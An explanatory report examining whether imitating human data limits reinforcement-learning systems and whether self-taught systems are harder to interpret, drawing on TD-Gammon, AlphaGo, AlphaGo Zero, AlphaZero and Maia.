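# Human data as a ceiling in reinforcement learning, and whether going beyond it makes AI harder to understand

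## The two claims, and what "ceiling" and "interpretable" mean

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a short essay from April 2025 by David Silver and Richard Sutton, is about what AI systems should learn from. Silver led reinforcement-learning research at Google DeepMind. Sutton, his former doctoral supervisor, is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and won the 2024 Turing Award. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, first learn by reproducing text that people wrote. Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people, on its own, "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks", and that systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. In a later passage on risks, they add that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking "may also make future AI systems harder to interpret".

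Both sentences are hedged. Silver and Sutton doubt that imitation is enough by itself, which still allows for systems that imitate first and then learn in other ways. They give the warning about interpretability a single sentence and no supporting measurements. Either claim could also be true without the other. Copying people might limit a system even if learning from experience made it no harder to understand, or self-taught systems might be harder to understand without being any better.

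### How a system learns from people or from experience

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with numerical settings that are adjusted during training. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) writes a policy as π(a|s), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. In a given chess position, a policy might give castling a probability of 0.7, a pawn push 0.2 and all other moves combined 0.1. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

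A reward is a number that marks how well things went. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss and nothing for the moves in between. The aim, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, is the policy with the highest expected total reward from the starting situation s₀:

V(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

Here R is the reward for each action in each situation, T is the last step, and E is the average over everything that might happen. A chess policy that wins 50% of its games, draws 30% and loses 20% has a value of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

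Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error towards that aim. The program plays games, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. If an early pawn sacrifice wins more often than the alternatives over a thousand games, the policy will choose it more often, even if no chess book has recommended it.

Imitation learning trains a policy on a record of what experts did and needs no reward. In chess, for example, training raises the probability that the policy gives to the expert's move in each recorded position. Suppose 70 of 100 masters castled in a position. A policy that copies them perfectly gives castling a probability of 0.7 whether or not it is the best move, because training doesn't use the results of the games. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same procedure to a language model, with example answers or worked solutions in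 place of chess moves.

Self-play is RL in which copies of the system serve as its opponents or partners. A noughts-and-crosses program that plays both X and O needs no archive of games, because each game it plays produces new positions and a result. *Beyond Games* (2023) reserves "self-play" for tasks with more than one player and uses "self-competition" for a program that tries to beat its own earlier score in a single-player task.

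Tree search means trying out sequences of moves before choosing one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) likens it to how human players look ahead in their heads, combined with a function that scores each position numerically. For example, a move that wins a knight looks good until the search finds that the opponent can reply with checkmate. Search can be added to any policy, whatever data it was trained on, and usually makes it play better. So when a self-taught program with search beats an imitator without it, the training data is only one of the differences between them.

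A base model is a language model that has been through pretraining but not yet any fine-tuning or RL. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous and mostly human-written collection. Given the words "The capital of France is", a base model will probably continue with "Paris", because that is what people usually write next. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. To calculate 17 × 24, for example, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then give 408. Engineers can follow pretraining with RL on a verifiable reward, which a computer works out by checking the result, such as whether a sum is correct, software passes a test, or a checking program accepts a proof. Nobody then has to show the model how to do the sum, although the base model has already learned from text written by many people doing sums.

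### Three ceilings

That last complication is one reason to be careful with the word "ceiling". Human data can limit a system through the actions it copies, the judgements that reward it, or the model its RL starts from. A system can escape one of these limits while still being subject to another.

The example ceiling is a limit on performance that comes from copying human actions. If it exists, a copying system should stop improving even as its network and dataset grow, and it should stop at a higher level when better players supply the games. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) describes this pattern. The change in level matters more than the plateau itself, because a system can also stall when the expert had information that the learner lacks, a possibility the same paper warns about. In that case, better players might not help.

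*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word for a model that surpasses the experts who generated its training data, which would count against an example ceiling. Whether a model has done this depends on which experts it is compared with. Players measure strength in Elo ratings, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. If a program trained on the games of people rated between 1,500 and 2,000 reaches 1,900, it is stronger than most of them but weaker than the best. At 2,100 it is stronger than all of them but still has almost no chance against a world champion. Language models learn from millions of writers, which makes it easier to surpass any single person. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that these models have capabilities beyond the scope of any one person. Even so, a model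 can know more subjects than anyone alive and still know less about each than the best specialist.

The rater ceiling comes from rewarding only what human judges recognise as good. A system under this ceiling learns by trial and error, but its reward is a person's opinion of an answer, formed before anyone has seen how the answer works out. Silver and Sutton argue that such a system therefore cannot discover strategies that its judges undervalue. The rater ceiling will often be higher than the example ceiling, because people can recognise things they could not make, such as a good joke.

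To detect a rater ceiling, researchers need a measure of performance that does not depend on the raters. Suppose a Go program is trained on a teacher's marks for its moves, while a computer records who wins. If the marks keep rising but the wins do not, or if the program gives up a winning move because the teacher marks it down, the teacher's judgement is a plausible limit. Researchers can check this by training an otherwise identical program that is rewarded only for winning. If that program does no better, something else is limiting both.

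The starting-model ceiling comes from what a model could already produce before RL. RL strengthens attempts that succeed, so if a base model never writes a correct proof of some theorem, RL has no correct proof to strengthen, though success on easier theorems may carry over. Researchers look for this ceiling with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred independent tries has a 1% chance of success with one sample and about a 92% chance with 256 (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). If RL raises the success rate on the first try, but the base model, given enough samples, solves every problem the trained model solves, then RL has made existing answers more frequent without adding new ones. Problems that the trained model solves and the base model misses even at very large *k* would be evidence that RL had gone further.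 The test is not conclusive, because a model can guess a short numerical answer without valid reasoning, and no finite number of failures proves that a model could never have succeeded.

### What people supply when they supply no examples

DeepMind (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained without human game records, as a step towards AI research's old ambition of superhuman performance with no human input. Training without game records falls far short of training without human input. People wrote the rules of Go, and training depends heavily on those rules because they let a computer generate any number of games and score each one without error.

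People also choose the reward. If every win earns a reward of 1, winning by thirty points is rewarded no more than winning by half a point. Rewarding the margin would produce a different style of play. Engineers choose the size and layout of the network, how it represents the board, the kind of search and when training stops. Outside board games, people make even more choices. A system that learns mathematics by RL needs problems, a language to state them in and a checker that someone has programmed. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that experience and human data are not opposites, since a dog learns from experience and its experience includes people.

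So when we say "without human data", we need to specify which kind: human games, worked solutions, human ratings, or human text for pretraining. Removing one kind can lift one ceiling without changing the others.

### Four senses of "interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used "interpretability" for several distinct ideas and often left it undefined. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined. Lipton mainly distinguishes transparency, which is an understanding of how a model works, from explanations given after the fact, which may be useful without revealing how the model works. He puts people's explanations of their own decisions in the second group, since they don't reveal how the brain works. Claims about self-taught systems require a somewhat finer division, into four senses.

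A system's behaviour is predictable when people can tell what it will do next. Researchers can measure this directly by showing people new situations, asking for the system's next action and counting the correct answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) applies a version of this test to explanations. An explanation counts as good insofar as it helps an evaluator reproduce a model's outputs on held-out inputs. However, the evaluator is a language model, which may predict the outputs correctly without using the explanation. For Go, *A ceiling for human expertise* discusses a figure that is easier to obtain, the percentage of positions in which a network's most probable move is the one a human professional played. Low agreement with professionals is only a hint of low predictability, because someone who has studied a program for months may well predict moves that she would never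 play herself.

A strategy is explainable when people can say why it works and, better still, use it. Expert commentary is weak evidence of this, because a fluent commentator can find a reason for almost any winning move. A stricter test is whether people can learn the strategy. One group of players studies the program's games, a comparison group spends the same time on other material, and both are then tested on positions they haven't seen. If the first group does better in the kind of position where the program's play was distinctive, they have learned something of its strategy.

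A network's internals are decodable when researchers can say what its parts compute. Lipton describes a similar property, decomposability, in which each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. His stricter standard, simulatability, requires that a person could work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. No large network meets that standard, whatever its training data, so in practice researchers apply a weaker one. They test whether a simple formula can detect a human concept, such as "the king is under attack", from the numbers inside the network. If it can, the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, they alter those numbers and check whether the choice of move changes as they would expect from the concept.

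Only some systems write out their reasoning, and this chain of thought must be both legible and faithful to count as interpretable. It is legible if a person can read and follow it, which researchers can test by asking readers to restate the steps or find a planted error. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. One test of faithfulness adds a hint to the question. If the hint changes the model's answer and the chain of thought never mentions it, the text has left out part of the cause. Another test edits a step in the middle and checks whether the conclusion changes. A chain of thought can be clear but unfaithful, which is arguably worse than gibberish because readers of gibberish at least know they haven't understood the reasoning.

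A system can do very well in one of these senses and very badly in another. A chess endgame tablebase is a stored table that gives the result under perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, and often the number of moves needed to reach that result. A program builds the table backwards, listing first the positions that are already checkmate, then those from which a player can give mate at once, then those in which the defender cannot avoid reaching one of these, and so on until it finds no more. A patient person can follow the method and check any entry against the entries for the positions one move later, so the internals are about as open to inspection as a machine's can be.

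The strategy behind a tablebase's moves, however, can be hard to understand. One position with seven pieces takes 549 moves to win, and the chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands some shorter tablebase wins no better than a novice does. A tablebase contains no human games. It also involves no neural network or learning, so neither can be the reason its moves are so hard to explain.

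### What would count as evidence of a trade-off

Very strong play may be hard to follow however the player learned, which is the main difficulty in testing whether giving up human data makes a system less interpretable. If a self-taught champion program baffles amateurs, the cause might be its training without human data or just its strength, since many human champions baffle amateurs too.

A fair comparison therefore changes only the use of human data. Two programs get the same network design, search and amount of computation. One learns from human games, or starts with them before turning to self-play, while the other uses self-play from the start. Researchers then take versions of equal strength, say 2,500 Elo each, and test both for predictability, explainable strategy and decodable internals, as well as written reasoning if the systems produce any. If the self-taught program scores lower,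 and does so again when the researchers repeat the training from scratch, that supports a trade-off, but only in the sense they tested. Equal scores would be evidence against a trade-off, and a self-taught program that people found easier to follow would be stronger evidence against it. A gap that appears only when the self-taught program is also the stronger player is weak evidence, because the difference in strength could explain it.

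It is hard to match two programs on both computation and strength, because programs that have used the same amount of computation seldom play equally well. Researchers can partly get around this by saving copies of both programs throughout training and plotting, for instance, the share of each copy's moves that people predict correctly against its Elo rating. But if imitation does stop at an example ceiling, there will be no pure imitator above it to compare with. At those strengths, the only program available for comparison is one that began with human games and went on to self-play. Comparing with it tests the effect of a human start, which is a narrower question than the one Silver and Sutton's warning raises.

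## Backgammon, Go and chess with and without human games, 1989–2018

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, came close to making this comparison in the early 1990s, when he trained some backgammon networks on moves chosen by experts and others by self-play. In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their checkers around the board in opposite directions. A player can also hit a lone opposing checker, sending it back to the start, or block the opponent's path. The dice make it impractical to look far ahead. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each, so a program would have to consider about 400 continuations for each turn it looked ahead. It therefore needs a good evaluation function, a formula or network that estimates who is likely to win from the current position.

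Tesauro's first program, Neurogammon, learned its evaluation function from a database of recorded expert games. Its input was the number of checkers at each location, plus a few features that Tesauro designed by hand to capture concepts experts use. It won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. Tesauro described its level of play as strong intermediate in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995).

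Its successor, TD-Gammon, began with random settings and played both sides of every game. "TD" stands for temporal difference, a learning method that Richard Sutton had published in 1988. After each turn, the algorithm changes the network's settings, w, by

Δw = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Pₖ

Here Pₜ is the network's estimate, at turn t, of White's chance of winning, and the sum runs over all positions k from the start of the game up to turn t. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.55 to 0.65 in one turn. The difference of 0.10 suggests that the earlier estimate was too low, so the algorithm adjusts the network's settings to raise it. The gradient ∇Pₖ gives the direction of adjustment that raises the estimate for position k. Older positions get a share of the same correction. With Tesauro's λ of 0.7, the position one turn further back gets 70% of it, the one before that 49%, and so on. The constant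 α, which he set at 0.1, controls the size of each step. At the end of the game, the actual result (1 if White won, 0 if Black did) replaces the next estimate, and everything the network learns about good play comes from these results.

### How the backgammon programs compared

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro compared backgammon networks that learned by self-play with networks trained on a database of more than 15,000 positions with expert choices. Both kinds received only the bare board as input, with no hand-made features. He tested them against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that human beginners beat about 40% of the time and experts about 75%. The best self-taught network won 66.2% of its games and the best expert-trained network 59.4%. When the two played each other 10,000 times, the self-taught network won 55% of the games. It also won 50% of 10,000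 games against Neurogammon, which did have hand-made features.

Self-play beat imitation here, but this is weak evidence for an example ceiling because the expert-trained network played much worse than the experts it learned from. It won 59% of its games against Gammontool, while the experts win 75%. The amount of training data is at least as plausible an explanation. The self-taught network had played 200,000 training games of 50 turns or more, which comes to over ten million positions, while the expert database had 15,000. Tesauro also suggested that a network copying an expert's strategy may get into complicated positions it cannot handle, while a self-taught network at least gets practice in the positions its own strategy leads to.

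TD-Gammon could compete with champions only after Tesauro had put some human knowledge back. He added all of Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input. Such features include the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit. He also enlarged the network and trained it on more than 300,000 games. It then won 73% of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon. The features remained in version 1.0 and every later version. Version 2.0 added a shallow search, and in a 40-game session version 2.1 finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro rated the self-taught network as a strong intermediate player with only the board position as input and a strong master with the features. The larger network and longer training account for some of that difference. The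 program also never learned when to double the stakes, so Tesauro used a formula from the 1970s for that decision.

The strong versions of TD-Gammon learned without human games but used human concepts. Tesauro thought the absence of games was an advantage. Backgammon experts had abandoned many firmly held beliefs over the previous 20 years, and a program trained to agree with them would have learned their mistakes along with their skill. Some of TD-Gammon's own preferences later changed how experts open the game. Tesauro was less sure that self-play would work elsewhere. Dice force a self-taught program into a wide variety of positions. He warned that in a game without chance, the program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. He expected programs for chess and Go to need an artificial source of randomness.

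### AlphaGo's human start

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid and compete to surround territory. Traditional methods had failed because, Plaat explains, the game is so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked in a program. Learning was the only option left, at first from databases of games. AlphaGo, which DeepMind presented in 2016, learned in three stages. First, a policy network learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in games played on KGS, an online Go server. It chose the human player's move in 57% of test positions. DeepMind then improved this network by self-play RL. Finally, a separate value network learned to predict the winner from any position, using the policy network's games against itself.

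During a match, AlphaGo combined the two networks in a tree search. The policy network narrowed the search to plausible moves, and the value network evaluated the resulting positions. AlphaGo also evaluated those positions by playing quick simulated games, called rollouts, to the end. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by 5 games to 0. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. AlphaGo's training still began with copying human moves at that point, and DeepMind removed the human games later.

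In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explained why they wanted to train without human games. They wrote that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even reliable data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner", meaning systems trained only to reproduce experts' decisions. For the ceiling they cited a 1984 book on expert systems, an older kind of program that stores specialists' knowledge, typically as rules, so in 2017 the ceiling was more of an assumption than a measured result. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was not involved in the research, said more bluntly in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* that with imitation "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans".

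### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero uses one network instead of AlphaGo's two. The network takes the current board and the seven positions before it as input, and produces two outputs. The first, p, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. For example, a v of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. The network's weights are random at the start of training, so neither output is useful at first.

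To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations in a tree search, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and, at every step, follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move so far. U encourages exploration:

U = C × P × √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves from that position, and C is a constant. At first the search favors moves that have a high P and that it has rarely tried. As N grows, U shrinks and the choice depends more on Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the average for each move that led there.

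Suppose the network gives three candidate moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search finds that the opponent has no good answer to the second move, so it spends 1,100 of its 1,600 simulations on that move, 400 on the first and 100 on the third. Dividing these counts by 1,600 gives the search probabilities, π, which are about 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06 for the first, second and third moves. These probabilities are usually much better than the network's because they take the opponent's replies into account.

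The program plays both sides of the game in this way and records π for every position. When the game is over, it works out the winner from the rules and records z for each position, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in predicting the winner. If v was 0.2, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 when the player won and (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 when the player lost.

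The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. Each search probability is multiplied by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, and the term is the sum of these products with its sign changed. For the three moves above, this gives 1.10. It would fall to its minimum, 0.78, if the network's probabilities equalled the search probabilities.

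The third term is the sum of the squares of all the network's settings, multiplied by a constant, c = 0.0001. It discourages extreme settings, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games.

The updated network then guides the next round of searches. Its better probabilities and evaluations help the search find better moves, which become the next targets. As a safeguard, each new version played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. AlphaGo Zero also used the artificial randomness that Tesauro had expected to be necessary. It added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, and for the first 30 moves of a game it chose moves at random in proportion to the search probabilities instead of always playing the top move.

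The second term of the loss is a form of imitation learning, in which AlphaGo Zero's network learns to imitate its own search. Unlike a fixed collection of human games, the search gets stronger as the network improves.

### The same network trained on human games

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on human games from KGS, using almost the same loss. The human player's move replaced the search probabilities, and the term for predicting the winner had only 1% of its usual weight, to prevent the network from memorising results. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network chose the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. The human-trained network also played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play.

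The two networks were also tested on predicting who had won the professional games. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network did better, but the paper's table gives it the higher mean squared error, 0.207 compared with 0.177 for the self-taught network. If the table is right, the self-taught network was better at predicting the winner even in games between people.

This is the comparison between the Go programs that comes closest to changing only the source of the data. Copying a large collection of human moves produced a weaker player than self-play did. But the human games came from a single collection, mostly by amateurs, while the self-taught network could produce as many new games as it needed. We therefore can't tell whether the human-trained network had reached a limit or whether more games or stronger players would have closed the gap.

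AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. That is about 27 times as many as a person would play in 50 years at ten games a day, which comes to about 180,000. A second version, with a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

The three-day version won 100 games to 0 against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. The 40-day version won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a later program that had learned from human games before turning to self-play. Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament, with five seconds per move, to calculate Elo ratings. In the table, AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are the versions that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

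| Program | Human games in training | Hand-made Go features | Hardware in the tournament | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | No | – | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating is 327 points higher than Master's, which gives it an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)), or about 0.87. It scored 0.89 in a 100-game match against Master, and chance could easily account for the difference. The agreement is a little surprising because each player had two hours of thinking time in the match, plus extra one-minute periods, and the longer time might have helped one program more than the other.

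### What the human games cost AlphaGo Master

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But AlphaGo Master also exceeded human level. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against the strongest human professionals. With an independent 95% chance of winning each game, it would have had less than a 5% chance of winning all 60 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Its real chance per game was therefore probably above 95%, which would put Master at least 500 Elo points above those opponents.

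Master had the same kind of network, RL algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with supervised learning from human games, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features and rollouts. Self-play then took it well past human level. So if Go has an example ceiling, it applies to imitation on its own, not to every system that has learned from people.

Starting RL from human play might still do some harm, because it may keep returning to human-like strategies and miss better ones. The 327-point gap between Master and Zero is the best available estimate of this harm, but it also includes the effects of the hand-made features, the rollouts and any difference in the amount of training. To isolate the effect of the human games, someone would have to give AlphaGo Zero a human start and change nothing else, preferably several times.

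The much larger gap between Lee and Master, 1,119 points, cannot come from removing human games, since both programs used them. Much of it may come from the network's architecture, although Silver and Hassabis give most of the credit to the new algorithm. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. Switching from AlphaGo Lee's design to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, raised the rating by more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one raised it by about another 600. These gains may not be the same size in other programs.

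Search has an even larger effect. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating drops from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's rating with search. This drop understates the contribution of search, because the network also learned its moves from searches during training.

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 while running on 4 TPUs to Lee's 48, so computing power during the games does not explain the result. Computation during training is harder to compare. AlphaGo Zero overtook Lee after 36 hours of training, while Lee had trained for several months, but hours are a poor measure of computation when the hardware differs. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a better training algorithm, so the 100–0 result, though more famous, is much weaker evidence about the effect of human data than the test with the same architecture.

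### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

In chess, programs had been stronger than people for years without copying them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and later programs continued to improve. Stockfish, the leading chess program in 2016, scored a position using a weighted sum of features that people had designed, such as pawn structure and king safety. Both people and computers had tuned the weights. Stockfish searched tens of millions of positions per second and used a library of openings and endgame tablebases.

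Researchers had also tried learned evaluation functions in chess, where self-play did not always produce the stronger program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes two examples. Giraffe, which learned by self-play, reached the level of an international master, while DeepChess, which learned from a database of expert games, reached the higher level of a strong grandmaster. The two programs also differed in other ways.

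AlphaZero applied a slightly more general version of AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. A separate network learned each game, starting from random play. Because chess and shogi games can end in a draw, the networks predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning. AlphaZero updated each network continuously, without waiting for each new version to beat the last. AlphaGo Zero had made eight training positions out of each Go position by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change the position's value. AlphaZero left out this step, which would not work in chess because pawns move in only one direction.

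In the 2017 experiments, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. It then played 100 chess games against Stockfish, with a minute per move, and lost none. The following year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a longer match in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, under conditions closer to those of a computer championship. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the other 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening library.

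That is a score of 57%, counting each draw as half a point, and corresponds to an Elo lead of only about 50 points. Frequent draws in top-level chess make differences in strength look smaller. In shogi, where draws are rare, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 points.

AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second in chess, a thousandth of Stockfish's 60 million. It needed fewer because its network directed the search to the most promising moves. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so these rates don't measure how much computation each used.

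Plaat sees the achievement as making one program both general and strong, when earlier programs had been strong only at the game they were built for. The chess result adds less to the case for an example ceiling, because Stockfish did not imitate human games and was already far better than any person. Its defeat shows that a learned evaluation function, with a suitable search, can do better than one that people have designed and refined over decades. That is a limit on how well people can put their knowledge into a program, and a program trained on human moves may or may not have the same limit.

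### What the programmers built in

The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that these programs had started from nothing. Silver and his co-authors had described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, and had put "without human knowledge" in their paper's title. Marcus replied in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the program's designers had built in a great deal. Besides the rules, they gave it a tree search, which it did not have to learn, and convolutional layers, which let a network recognise the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board. For Go, they also built in the board's rotations and reflections. Most of the authors, including Fan Hui, knew Go well.

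Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with the system DeepMind had built a few years earlier to play Atari video games. The Atari system had no rules, no tree search and nothing specific to any one game beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick moves. Marcus assumes it could not have mastered Go. If so, part of AlphaGo Zero's success must come from the extra structure its designers supplied, and the program is evidence for building in the right things at the start. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and did not report the failure, but he offers no evidence for this. He is more careful about his general conclusion, acknowledging that the programs play extremely well and that nobody has searched systematically for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help most across many problems.

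Part of the reply is in the AlphaGo Zero paper, where Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they supplied: the rules, a scoring method, the shape of the board and its symmetries. They and Marcus largely agree on what the program contained but disagree about whether to call it a blank slate.

AlphaZero is a better reply because it did not use one of the items on the list, the symmetries of the Go board. It still won 61% of its games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero after the same number of training steps, so knowledge of the symmetries was convenient but not necessary. AlphaZero also used the same convolutional design in chess and shogi, although the design suits those games less well because the value of a square depends on its location and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

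Neither point rebuts Marcus's argument about tree search. AlphaZero kept the search, and AlphaGo Zero's rating was 2,130 points lower without it. Search also depends on the rules, because to look ahead, a program must work out exactly which position each move leads to. The first version of TD-Gammon is a partial counterexample. Its input was just the bare board, and it compared only the positions it could reach in one move, but it got no further than a strong intermediate level.

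Still, a search procedure and a set of rules contain no advice on which moves are good. A program that has them can end up with a strategy that no person has played, and its designers' skill at Go does not limit how strong it becomes. Marcus's objection therefore applies to the phrase "without human knowledge" but not to the claim about human games. It matters more for where else the method might work. Marcus thought the results showed that this machinery was probably enough for games like Go and chess, in which two players with opposed interests can both see the whole board and nothing depends on chance. He doubted that it would be enough even for some other games, such as Diplomacy, in which players have to form alliances.

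## What people could understand of self-taught players, 1990s–2025

By 2018, programs that had never seen a human game played Go and chess better than any person. Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied what goes on inside neural networks, had a conjecture that bears on how well people could understand such programs. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, described a curve that Olah used to explain how the difficulty of understanding a model changes as it gets stronger.

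Very simple models are easy to understand. In a linear regression, each input has one coefficient, which shows how much that input counts. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because, Olah thought, they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled ones. As models get stronger still, their concepts become crisper and the models become easier to understand again. For example, Olah found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to understand than the older and weaker AlexNet. He guessed that models would keep getting easier to understand until about human-level performance, and that beyond that point they would use concepts that are equally crisp but alien to people.

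Hubinger warned that this was his own interpretation of Olah's views and that the curve was a guess. The curve relates interpretability to a model's strength, not to the source of its training data. If Olah is right, a network that starts with human games and goes on to self-play should become hard to understand at about the same strength as one that uses self-play from the start. Many self-taught systems would then be hard to interpret, as Silver and Sutton warn, but the cause would be their strength rather than the lack of human data.

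### Predicting moves

Most figures on predictability measure how often a network picks the move that a person played, not how often people can predict the network's move. In the test by Silver and colleagues, the self-taught Go network matched professionals' moves about five percentage points less often than the human-trained one. The larger and stronger AlphaGo Zero network, after 40 days of self-play, matched them in 51.3% of positions, closing a little under half of that gap. Its greater depth may explain the closer match.

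Silver and colleagues thought the self-taught program might have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play", because it matched fewer human moves but played better. Judging by the percentages alone, the difference seems modest, since even the network trained to copy people chose a different move from the professional in 46% of positions, presumably in part because a Go position often has several good moves. But an average over whole games can hide a large difference in the few positions that decide them.

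A program that starts by learning from people can still play moves that people don't expect. AlphaGo learned this way, yet it played the best-known surprising move in computer Go. This was move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, and it astonished the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play it was 1 in 10,000.

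A comparison in chess takes more account of players' strength. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine networks, called Maia, on games from the website Lichess, each using players from a different rating band between about 1,100 and about 1,900. They based the design on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, but Maia chose its moves without search because looking ahead made it worse at predicting people. Each Maia network was most accurate for players close to its own band, and at best it matched slightly more than half of their moves, while Leela matched fewer and Stockfish fewer still.

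McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tested weaker versions of Stockfish, which searched less deeply, and of Leela, which used networks from earlier in training. These versions did not predict weaker players' moves as well as Maia did, so greater strength can't be the only reason engines predict people poorly. A self-taught network that plays at a club player's level still makes different moves and mistakes from a club player. People would probably also find Maia's moves easier to predict than Leela's, but the experiment did not test this.

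Agreement between people and programs can also change because people change. *Hybrid social learning* describes a comparison of human moves in Go games from the last 300 years with the choices of an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement rose gradually over the centuries and then steeply from 2017, when such an algorithm became available to the public. The comparison used the same algorithm for every game, so the rise must come from changes in how people played. Low agreement with the professionals of 2016 may be partly because they had not yet had a chance to study the program.

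### Learning strategies from the programs

Backgammon players had changed how they played because of a self-taught program more than 20 years earlier. For decades, a player who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had usually "slotted", placing a single checker on a valuable point in the home board and hoping to cover it with another on the next turn before the opponent could hit it. TD-Gammon rated it better to separate the two rearmost checkers. In 1995, Tesauro reported that experts had tried this and that slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play. Players could test such advice with rollouts, in which each option is played out thousands of times. Rollouts estimate which option wins more often, but players still have to work out why.

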